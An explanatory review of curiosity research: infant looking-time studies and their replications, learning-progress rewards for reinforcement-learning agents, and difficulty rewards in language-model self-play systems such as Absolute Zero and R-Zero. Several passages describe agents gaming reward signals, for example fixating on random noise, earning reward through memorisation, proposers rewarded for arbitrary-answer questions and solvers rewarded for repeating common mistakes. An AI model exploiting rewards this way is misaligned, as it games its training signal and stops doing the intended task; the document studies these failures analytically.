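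Children were more curious when the answer would teach them more, whether about the squirrel (coefficient 0.27) or about how well the machine worked (0.25). These coefficients were about half those for the 55 adults. Children were less curious when the result was more surprising (−0.21), partly because of how the game was designed. If the squirrel only gives candy, an empty machine proves that the squirrel did not interfere, so the result can be unexpected and still leave nothing to ask about the squirrel. The study shows that surprise does not always produce curiosity, but it doesn't show that surprise generally reduces it. Children, but not adults, were also more curious when they were more uncertain, even after accounting for expected learning, so young learners may rely partly on simpler cues.

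If children direct their attention towards what they can best learn, they should learn more when they control what happens next. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months, split evenly into three groups. Four unfamiliar objects appeared on a screen. In the curiosity group, an infant who looked at an object for 0.7 seconds triggered a recording that named it three times. The second group heard the names in an order that an infant in the first group had chosen, and the third heard them in random order.

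The researchers then showed two of the objects, named one and measured how much the infants' looking shifted towards it.

| Group | Average shift towards the named object |
|---|---|
| Infant's own choices | 8.5 percentage points |
| Another infant's choices | 9.8 percentage points |
| Random order | 8.0 percentage points |

The differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.90). The Bayes factor was 8.07 in favour of no difference, which is fairly strong evidence but below the team's preset threshold of 10. All three groups seemed to have learned some of the words, although the curiosity group's result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

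The design left little room for a benefit from choice, because there were only four words and infants in the curiosity group triggered about 3.5 of them on average. Every group therefore learned about much the same objects. Bazhydai and colleagues can't confirm that the infants realised their gaze controlled the screen. They planned the sample size to detect a large effect and acknowledge that they may have missed a smaller one. Earlier studies conflict. Infants who pointed at an object before a lesson remembered more about it, but two- to four-year-olds using a touchscreen learned words better when they could not choose.

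Results from an early version of the procedure fit less well with the idea that infants seek the most informative object. When infants could choose freely, they triggered only 1.72 of the four objects on average and often chose the same one several times in a row. The repeats may have helped them consolidate a word, or they may simply have kept looking at the same place. The researchers then prevented consecutive repeats and excluded infants who triggered fewer than three objects, so the final version partly imposed the variety that a curious learner would be expected to seek.

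Surprise has improved learning more reliably than choice has. Infants learn more readily about objects that have just violated their expectations. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page lists a 2025 paper by Cao, Smith-Flores and colleagues that extends this effect to violations of social expectations. An agent could use this finding without a curiosity reward by training more on the surprising events it encounters instead of seeking them out.

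### How reliable is looking time?

Most of these conclusions rest on small samples. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) gathered 76 studies of how infants aged three to twelve months react to unexpected physical and social events. The studies included 1,899 infants, an average of 25 per study. Small studies give imprecise estimates and tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 15 infants in each of two groups, as in Gerken and colleagues' word-list experiments, the observed difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

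A recent replication shows how much results can change with a larger sample. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as *ga ti ti*, then tested them with new syllables that followed or broke the pattern. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer when the pattern changed, and the average listening time was 40 per cent longer. The result became a standard example of rule learning in infancy.

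In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in 30 laboratories with new syllables suited to many languages. They analysed 650 infants aged five to twelve months and found no difference in looking between sequences that followed the rule and those that broke it (Bayes factor of 29.7 in favour of no effect). Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce one or two. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking did not change the result. Infants also showed no effect in a laboratory that accidentally played the syllables for four minutes instead of two.

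Looking times did show clear habituation, falling on average from about 7.5 seconds on the first test trial to 5.1 on the twelfth. Infants were therefore responding to the procedure, but their looking times do not establish whether they had learned the rule. They may have failed to learn it, or they may have learned it and found both kinds of sequence equally interesting. Any attempt to infer an infant's objective from looking time faces the same ambiguity. The replication does not overturn Gerken and colleagues' findings, which concern older infants and the time they spent listening to material while they learned it. But those findings came from groups as small as Marcus's and also depend on listening times, so they need a large replication before engineers rely heavily on them.

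*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of such projects. The first confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults often use with babies. The next three produced null results or results in the opposite direction. McMillan and colleagues note that longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks cannot tell these apart.

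They also point out that larger samples do not make the measurement of any one infant more reliable. Many infant measures give inconsistent results when researchers test the same child twice. This matters for the link that de Boer and colleagues found between infants' sensitivity to information gain and their later IQ. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the measured differences in sensitivity were real and stable. Even if true sensitivity predicted IQ perfectly, measured sensitivity could then explain only about 30 per cent of the variation in IQ. The study's flexible model explained 22 per cent, so either the measure is more reliable than that, the true relationship is remarkably strong, or the 22 per cent estimate is too high.

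Some infant measures do seem to capture stable differences. *Stable individual differences in infants' responses to violations of intuitive physics* (Bownds, 2021) describes a study in which Perez and Feigenson tested children at 11 and 17 months. Infants' responses to impossible events at the two ages were related to each other and to later curiosity. Their responses to ordinary events showed neither relationship, so the link cannot come just from some infants looking longer at everything.

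Averages can hide individual patterns in habituation too. If every infant watched an animal closely until suddenly recognising it and then ignored it, but some did so after two exposures and others after seven, average looking would decline smoothly even though no individual infant's looking did. A brief preference for the familiar animal could also disappear from the average if it came at a different time for each infant. In the RANCH experiment, each infant saw the familiar animal in at most three test trials, far too few to draw an individual curve and many fewer than Piantadosi and colleagues had for the box displays.

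## Rewarding artificial agents for learning progress

An agent receives a learning-progress reward when its predictions improve, so the reward should fade when the agent watches either static or a steady lamp. Learning progress is hard to measure because the agent has to estimate a small change in its own accuracy from errors that also vary by chance.

### Estimates of progress from 1991 to 2020

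*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) replaced the prediction-error reward that Schmidhuber had proposed the same year, for two reasons. An agent with that reward settles on the random parts of its environment, and it has no reason to learn easy things before hard ones. The new system had a world model, which predicts the next observation, and a confidence network, which predicts how wrong the world model will be. Both networks adjust after each observation, and the reward is the resulting change in the confidence network's estimate. If the estimated error in some place falls from 0.30 to 0.28, the agent receives a reward of 0.02. If the agent is predicting coin flips, the estimate soon settles and the reward averages zero.

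Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others predictable. The system's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. He did not compare it with any other method, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead of error.

A simpler version of the idea bases the reward on how much the model's error on an observation falls after training on that same observation. This rewards memorising. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin, sees heads (recorded as 1) and shifts its forecast to 0.55. Its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05, although the model is no better at predicting the next toss. If tails comes next, the forecast moves back down and the agent is rewarded again. The agent will keep getting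 rewards from coin tosses as long as the model's learning rate stays constant.

Bhaskara and Wang tested this one-step reward in their half-noisy grid. The agent's final error on the learnable half was 2.94, lower than the prediction-error agent's 7.11 but higher than the 2.35 from random movement. They blame the noise-level estimate, which rests on a single observation and is only as good as the world model.

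Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, had already objected that comparing a learner's error just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance. They added that the comparison cannot work for a learner that memorises examples at once. Such a learner can reproduce any random picture it has just stored, so its error on that picture drops to zero and it earns a full reward for noise.

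Their own field was developmental robotics, which builds robots that acquire skills in stages, as children do. They wanted a robot that could move between activities, which creates another problem. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it follows a moving light. If progress is measured by overall error, switching from gripping to following counts as progress of 0.6, though the robot has learned nothing. A robot rewarded this way would spend its time switching between activities.

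Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compared errors only within similar situations. Their robot starts with a single region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region holds too many examples, the system splits it in two so that the outcomes on each side are as uniform as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The system averages about 25 recent errors in a region and subtracts the result from the same average 15 predictions earlier. A positive difference is learning progress. The averaging reduces the effect of chance but delays the robot's response to a change.

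In one experiment, a physical robot was placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It started with things that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and it avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. To keep the results easy to interpret, the robot was designed to pursue only the progress it expected from its next action. The experiment therefore did not test whether a robot would go through a period of little progress to reach something worth learning.

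Kim, Sano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020). They begin by imagining an infant on a playground bench who loses interest in a motionless ball and rustling leaves, then settles on a parent playing peekaboo. Their agent stands in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn its head. Spheres in the four quarters of the room stay still, move back and forth, wander at random or behave like animate beings, for example by chasing each other.

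The agent keeps two copies of its world model. The new copy trains normally, and after each update the old copy moves a small step towards it:

θ_old ← γ × θ_old + (1 − γ) × θ_new

Here θ stands for all the parameters of a model, and γ is 0.9995 (not the discount factor). This makes the old copy an average of past models, with a mean age of about 2,000 updates. The reward is the old copy's error on a fresh observation minus the new copy's error on it. Neither copy has trained on that observation, so memorising earns no reward.

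The next table gives each agent's final performance (the inverse of its prediction error) as a multiple of the performance of an agent that turned at random. The "mixture" room had one sphere or pair of spheres of each type, and the "noise" room had three random wanderers and one animate behaviour. The last column counts how often each agent fixated on noise across eight versions of the animate behaviour.

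| Reward | Mixture room | Noise room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress since the running average | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The agent whose reward compared its current model with the one from the previous update never fixated on noise. But in seven of the eight versions it showed no preference in what it watched, because successive models were too similar to produce a useful reward. Progress has to be measured over a period long enough for the model to change noticeably.

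The two top scores are uncertain because their standard errors are 3.57 and 5.29, and Kim and colleagues plotted only the best five of ten runs for each method. They also gave the agent the spheres' positions, so it did not have to learn from pixels. The poor result for disagreement conflicts with tests by Joseph and colleagues, in which plain disagreement kept working in noisy puzzles. Kim and colleagues used three models, whose forecasts for the random wanderers never converged.

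### How Learning Progress Monitoring works

Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains a second network to predict the error the old model would have made, so it doesn't need a copy of that model.

The first network, the dynamics model, is an ordinary forward model. The agent computes the mean squared error (MSE) of its prediction, averaged over all pixels, and takes the natural logarithm. The second network, the error model, receives the same inputs and predicts the log error of the previous version of the dynamics model. The reward is

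r_intrinsic = g(o_t, a_t) − log MSE_t

where g is the error model's prediction and MSE_t is the dynamics model's actual error at step t. The agent stores everything it observes in a large memory and its latest log errors in a short queue, which held about 100 entries in the experiments. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the memory and the error model trains on the queue. The queue contains only errors made before the update, so the error model always lags behind. The reward stays at zero until the queue is full.

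Suppose the previous version had an error of 0.08 when predicting what lies behind a door, and the updated version has an error of 0.04. The error model predicts a log error of ln 0.08, or −2.53, and the actual log error is ln 0.04, or −3.22. The reward is the difference, 0.69, or ln 2, and any halving of the error earns the same reward.

Now suppose the agent watches static. Its error is 0.5 on half of the looks and 0.125 on the other half, and training changes neither figure. The log errors are −0.69 and −2.08, so the error model learns to predict their average, −1.39. The agent's reward is −0.69 on each high-error look and 0.69 on each low-error look, which averages to zero. A lucky forecast earns the same reward as a real halving of the error, and only averaging over many visits can distinguish them. In Kim and colleagues' method, the old and new copies of the model would give the same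 forecast for the same picture of static, so the reward would be zero on every look. Hou and colleagues' method avoids running an old model, but its reward fluctuates more.

The table shows the logarithm's effects by applying the formula to the steady lamp from the earlier coin-and-lamp example, assuming the model updates after every look.

| Look at the lamp | Forecast for "on" | Squared error | Reward |
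|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | none yet |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.063 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 101/102 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The reward fades slowly as the agent masters the lamp, because it depends on the ratio between successive errors and not on their size. Over these looks it adds up to 7.9. If the reward were simply the drop in squared error, it would total 0.25, nearly all of it from the first few looks. In a neural network, errors eventually stop falling, and the reward then stops too.

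For a single coin, the logarithm can reward a worse forecast. Suppose a model changes its forecast for heads from the correct 0.5 to 0.9. Its error is now 0.01 on heads and 0.81 on tails. Its average error rises from 0.25 to 0.41, but its average log error falls from −1.39 to −2.41 because the logarithm gives so much weight to near-perfect guesses. The formula counts this as progress of 1.02. With thousands of independent pixels, the effect almost disappears because the agent averages the errors before taking the logarithm. It could matter for a robot with only a few sensors.

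### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues connect their reward to the information gain about the model's parameters from a batch of data. They assume that each observation is the true prediction plus independent Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve), and that the probability a model gives to the data depends only on its mean squared error. They then prove two things:

1. The reward is at least the information gain divided by c, a positive constant equal to half the number of observations.
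2. The reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The paper describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that a larger reward corresponds to more learning. The theorem doesn't establish this. It proves only a lower bound and a shared zero point, so the less informative of two informative sources could still receive the larger reward.

Suppose an agent considers four models equally likely and can collect 20 observations from one of two sources, so c is 10. At source A, three models have the same error, and the fourth has an error four times as large. At source B, one model has the smallest error, and the other three have errors 1.32 times as large.

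| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| What the data show | One model is wrong | One model is probably right |
| Information gain | 0.42 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Reward in the theorem | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The agent learns almost three times as much from source B, but it gets a higher reward from source A. The reward depends on how badly the rejected model performed, whereas information gain hardly changes once the data have ruled a model out. Both sources satisfy the theorem. Under its assumptions, the theorem provides a useful but weaker guarantee that the reward cannot be zero if the agent learns something from a source, or positive if it learns nothing.

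The reward in the theorem also differs from the reward in the algorithm. The theorem's reward is the average log error over every model the agent considered possible before it saw the data, minus the log error of the model that fits those data best. This reward can never be negative. The algorithm averages the past errors of its only dynamics model and tests the updated version on an observation it has not trained on. Its reward is negative on half the looks in the static example. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to the algorithm.

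Hou and colleagues use a second theorem to justify predicting an expected error instead of running the old model again. They argue that a comparison with one old model could give a negative reward even though the agent had learned something. Their proof needs an old model that fits the data better than the new one, but they say that in practice their new model is the best-fitting one, so no old model can fit better. The argument can be partly repaired, because if the old model happens to fit as well as the new one, the reward is zero even when the data have ruled out many other models, and the lower bound fails. This supports averaging over many possible models, but it does not show that averaging one model's past errors has the same benefit.

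Hou and colleagues say the theorems are difficult to analyse without assuming Gaussian noise. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### Benchmark results

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A zero always led to the identical zero, and a one led to a random digit from two to nine. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. With the noise-subtraction method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, this took about 400 steps, and the reward was higher for the random transition in the meantime. A third method, EDT, gives a novelty bonus for observations far from earlier ones in the same episode. It gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

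In the next test, agents explored a three-dimensional maze without any task reward. The maze had three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In one noisy condition, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the other, an agent that stood idle saw a random photograph instead of the maze. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Best method | Places visited by the best method |
|---|---|---|
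| No noise | EDT | 1,276 |
| Noisy wall | Learning Progress Monitoring | 1,434 |
| Noise when idle | Learning Progress Monitoring | 1,340 |

Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 places across the three conditions, 7.6 per cent more than the next-best method. That average implies that it visited about 1,269 places in the maze without noise, so EDT's lead there was tiny, and that it explored more with noise than without. Nothing in the method explains why a noisy wall should help, so part of the difference between conditions may be chance.

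The method's drawback is clearer in MountainCar, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers removed the usual rewards and placed three reward points at random. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control could freeze the car and show the agent random numbers. EME in the table is another novelty bonus based on the distance between observations.

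| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth of seven methods, almost 15 percentage points behind disagreement. With noise, it came first and lost the smallest share of its coverage, but it led disagreement by only six points. Each figure comes from five runs. If the spreads that Hou and colleagues report are standard deviations, the standard error of that six-point lead is about seven points, so the two methods may be equally good with noise. The gap without noise is about three and a half times its standard error.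 The evidence that Learning Progress Monitoring covers less than disagreement without noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it covers more with noise. Its lead over the other five methods with noise is larger, though its lead over EDT is also uncertain.

In this task, a designer who expects no noise would do better with a reward other than learning progress. One likely reason is that progress can be measured only after the model has improved. A novelty bonus rewards the agent on its first visit to a new place, whereas a progress reward compares the model's error there with the error model's prediction, and the error model has no data on that place either.

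In three Atari games, the agents also earned game points. The researchers added two idle actions to each game, which brought up random photographs in the noisy versions. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest average score in four of the six game versions. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the highest average score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but lost its entire score when noise was added.

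On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many. The intrinsic reward during this run changed as it should under this method. It declined as the agent got used to the rooms it could reach, then jumped at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a new part of the game.

Hou and colleagues tested their method in Lava Crossing, a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, which kills it. They chose it because too much curiosity can be fatal there. Their method did about as well as a prediction-error reward with inverse dynamics features, and both did much better than the remaining methods. Rewarding progress instead of error brought no visible safety benefit, at least in a world where lava behaves predictably. An agent soon learns what lava does, and after that neither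 reward gives it much reason to step in.

The method needs about as much computation as noise subtraction and much less than disagreement.

### The evidence from adults

Hou and colleagues say that recent neuroscience inspired their method, but the study they cite, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), is a behavioural experiment with adults. The analysis covered 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right.

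The families differed in difficulty. In the easiest, one visible feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined its preferred food. In the next, the monsters varied in two features but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the preferred food was random each time, so nobody could learn it. Everyone played 15 compulsory rounds with each family and then 250 rounds with whichever families they chose. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the others no goal.

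| Family | Share of rounds, told to learn | Share of rounds, no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn spent more rounds on the unlearnable family than on any other, about 92 of 250. People without a goal spent slightly less than a quarter of their rounds on it, close to what random choice would produce. Neither group behaved like the infants in Gerken and colleagues' experiments, who stopped listening sooner when they could not learn the pattern.

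The adults' persistence may have been sensible, because they expected a test on all four families and were not told that one had no rule. After repeated failure, they might reasonably have concluded that the rule was hard and needed more practice. But people who expected no test and mastered all three learnable families also favoured the two hardest families, one of which was random.

The case for learning progress comes from a statistical model of each person's choices. Ten and colleagues assumed that a family's attraction depends on two quantities:

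attraction = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the percentage of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and LP is the difference in that percentage between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. The weights w_PC and w_LP vary from person to person. Even after allowing for its extra term, a model with both PC and LP fitted better than a model with only one for 71 per cent of the players told to learn and 74 per cent of the others. People's choices therefore depended on recent changes in their performance as well as on its level.

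However, the average weight on progress was small. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.06 for players told to learn and 0.08 for the rest, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many people must have had negative weights, and so tended to avoid families in which their performance was changing. The study supports the claim that people are sensitive to progress, but not that they generally seek it.

Players whose choices mainly followed progress learned more and spent less time on the random family. About 64 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of players who mainly sought out families with low scores. Ten and colleagues conclude that following progress protects people from wasting effort, but the causation could run the other way. Someone who works out the hardest rule while practising it will show rising scores in the family they keep choosing, so the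 model will classify them as following progress.

Progress is also hard to detect over 15 rounds. For a player guessing at random, the scores in the two parts of the window differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so the random family would often appear to show progress. An artificial agent that measures its progress over a handful of observations has the same problem, which is why Oudeyer and colleagues and Kim and colleagues average over longer periods.

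### Newer methods in 2026

All the benchmark results for Learning Progress Monitoring above come from the team that developed it. Bhaskara and Wang's grid would be a good independent test, but the progress reward they ran there was the one-step version. Learning Progress Monitoring predicts the old error and rewards progress already made. Bhaskara and Wang's own method instead rewards progress still to come, using a critic that predicts the error that will remain after training. Their method should help in a new place, where the current error is high and the agent has not yet had time to improve. Their agent took 13,400 steps to bring its error on the learnable half of the grid below 3.0, compared with 34,400 for the agent with one-step progress.

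Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, question whether a fall in error is the right thing to measure. Neural networks sometimes train for a long time without visible improvement and then improve abruptly. During such a plateau, the average reward from Learning Progress Monitoring would be zero, just as it is for static, so the agent would have no reason to stay until the improvement came. If the error rose temporarily while the network reorganised what it had learned, the agent would lose reward.

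Learning progress can also be measured through changes in the network's parameters. Each observation produces a gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the parameters. A running average of past gradients, called the momentum, keeps the directions that many observations share, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. The reward is high when a new observation pushes strongly on parameters that are already moving consistently, whether with the movement or against it.

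In one experiment, an agent chose among four groups of images whose labels contained 0, 50, 67 or 75 per cent noise. A prediction-error reward drew the agent to the noisiest group. With the new reward, it divided its time almost equally among the four, neither seeking noise nor avoiding it. In another experiment, every label was learnable but some groups were harder. The agent started with the groups in which its error was falling fastest and left the slow ones until later. Schmidhuber wanted this order in 1991, but the agent learned no faster than one that chose images at random. The reward was more useful in four navigation tasks with several rooms. When Blad and colleagues replaced prediction error with it in a curiosity method that used inverse dynamics features, the agent recovered exploration it had lost to unpredictable observations.

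Researchers still use error-based curiosity. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a study of robots that learn to see by moving, reviews progress rewards but computes its own curiosity signal from the errors of a vision model and a world model.

Large language models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, a process called in-context learning. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) examines whether the prediction errors of such a learner could supply a curiosity reward. It defines learning progress as the rise in an observation's log probability once the model has learned from it, so the agent has to compute that probability both before and after learning. An in-context learner's prediction errors provide only the first value, because the model predicts each observation before seeing it and then moves on to the next. The paper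 concludes that these errors cannot yield a learning-progress reward for environments in general, although it finds the reward itself desirable for exploration.

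## Rewarding intermediate difficulty when AI systems set their own tasks

Developers train many language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Good problems are scarce, so in some systems one model writes problems for another to solve. The problem-writer usually gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. This is a curiosity reward based on difficulty, and it can be high for questions with arbitrary answers, much as a prediction-error reward is high for television static.

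### Why partly solved tasks teach the most

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely, and by how much. If five of ten attempts succeed, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

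With a success rate of p, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Hard problems also waste many groups, because at p = 0.01 all 16 attempts in a group fail about 85 per cent of the time.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the best one obtainable when a penalty with weight β discourages large changes. They state that this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a lower bound that is highest at p = 0.5.

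The inequality fails at p = 0.5 and β = 1, where the divergence is 0.120 and the supposed minimum is 0.125. The expression is a good approximation when β is large, but when β is small the divergence peaks near p = β. At β = 0.01, the model is almost twice as far from its optimum on a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts as on one it solves half the time. The model would seldom find that improvement, because most groups of attempts would contain no success. The case for intermediate difficulty therefore depends much more on how much a model can learn from a few attempts than on how much there is to learn.

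Filtering by difficulty helped. Bae and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, keeping only problems with success rates in a band around one half. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.2 and 4.5 points. When they removed only the problems that the smaller model never solved, it averaged about 24.9, slightly below the 26.3 it reached with no filter.

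### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes short Python programs and inputs for them. As solver, it has to work out a missing part, which can be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Python runs the programs to find the correct answers and check the solver's. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

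r_propose = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

Among tasks that the solver gets right at least once, this reward favours the hardest, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A very hard task often looks impossible because the solver fails all n attempts, and the task then gets no reward. The expected reward for a task with success rate p is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, this is highest when the success rate is about 26 per cent.

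Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. A Llama model's average rose by 3.2 points, but the model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning.

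The difficulty reward may account for little of this improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training with and without it. The model started with averages of 46.6 on programming and 40.5 on mathematics. These rose to 56.9 and 47.7 with the difficulty reward, and to 55.0 and 48.0 without any reward for the proposer. The version without the reward ran only once, so small differences between the two mean little. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) moved the reward's peak to 50 per cent in Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

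### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, remove the external checker. They make two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that later training treats as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

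r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − repetition penalty)

Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree and 0 when all ten do. The penalty is the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers matched the label.

Here p̂ measures agreement, not correctness, so the Solver can earn rewards by repeating a common mistake. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists this among their main risks.

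Huang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9, although their abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.49 points. When they trained a Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger, which had never received the difficulty reward, the average rose to 45.0, about a third of the full gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the untrained Challenger's questions produced about two thirds of the gain.

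The improvement did not last. The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results over four rounds. Another language model, Gemini, judged whether the labels were correct.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

In a separate check with GPT-4o, accuracy was higher but also fell, with 79, 69 and 63 per cent of labels correct in the first three rounds. Wrong labels are probably not the only reason the models get worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on its own output also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases.

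Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began a lasting decline in round 9. The variance of the Solver's rewards did not predict the decline. They also fitted a small language model to one round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This difference was a more useful signal. It reached zero in round 3, and they use it to decide when to stop training. They call it learnable information gain, but more random text would also be harder to predict and would count as a gain.

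### The ambiguous question as a noisy TV

Suppose a proposer asks whether a 40-minute walk is long and picks "yes" or "no" at random as the correct answer. The solver can only guess, so it is right half the time. It might memorise that answer, but this would not help with the next such question. If the proposer keeps writing questions like this, the solver's success rate will stay at 50 per cent, and a reward that peaks at 50 per cent will stay at its maximum. Similarly, a reward that peaks at a fixed level of surprisal is high for a suitably chosen random source.

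Absolute Zero's formula gives a yes-or-no question of this kind a reward of about 0.5. A question with four options and a random answer has a success rate of 25 per cent, so its reward when calculated from eight attempts is 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest average possible.

R-Zero has no answer key, but its reward has the same weakness. If the Solver is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", the Challenger earns 0.75 on average, and the question passes the filter 89 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove many ambiguous questions because the Solver's answers to them will rarely agree. That can work when many answers are possible, but when there are only two, the most common answer always accounts for at least half of the attempts. Training on that answer then makes the Solver more consistent on the question, which lowers the Challenger's reward,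 but the Solver has only learned to repeat an arbitrary answer.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus to R-Zero's reward when three solvers give different answers. Scores on competition mathematics rose by 1.34 points, but the model had one more round of training than the R-Zero model it was compared with, which could explain the gain. Ambiguous questions would also earn the bonus. Forward models eventually stop disagreeing about a coin flip because their forecasts can all settle on one half. Each of these solvers gives a single answer, so all three could keep disagreeing about an open-ended question with no correct answer.

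### Checkable answers and filters

Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This removes much of the randomness, but a program with two equally likely outputs still has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Ten runs would reduce that chance to one in 512.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this filter. The solver had to predict the outputs of programs written either in Python or in a small language in which each program always gives the same result. In one version, the rewards depended on the true outputs. In the other, the solver earned more when its answers agreed with each other, and the proposer's reward depended on answers it supplied itself. The table gives the share of correct predictions after training.

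| Rewards and filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True outputs, with filter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs, no filter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
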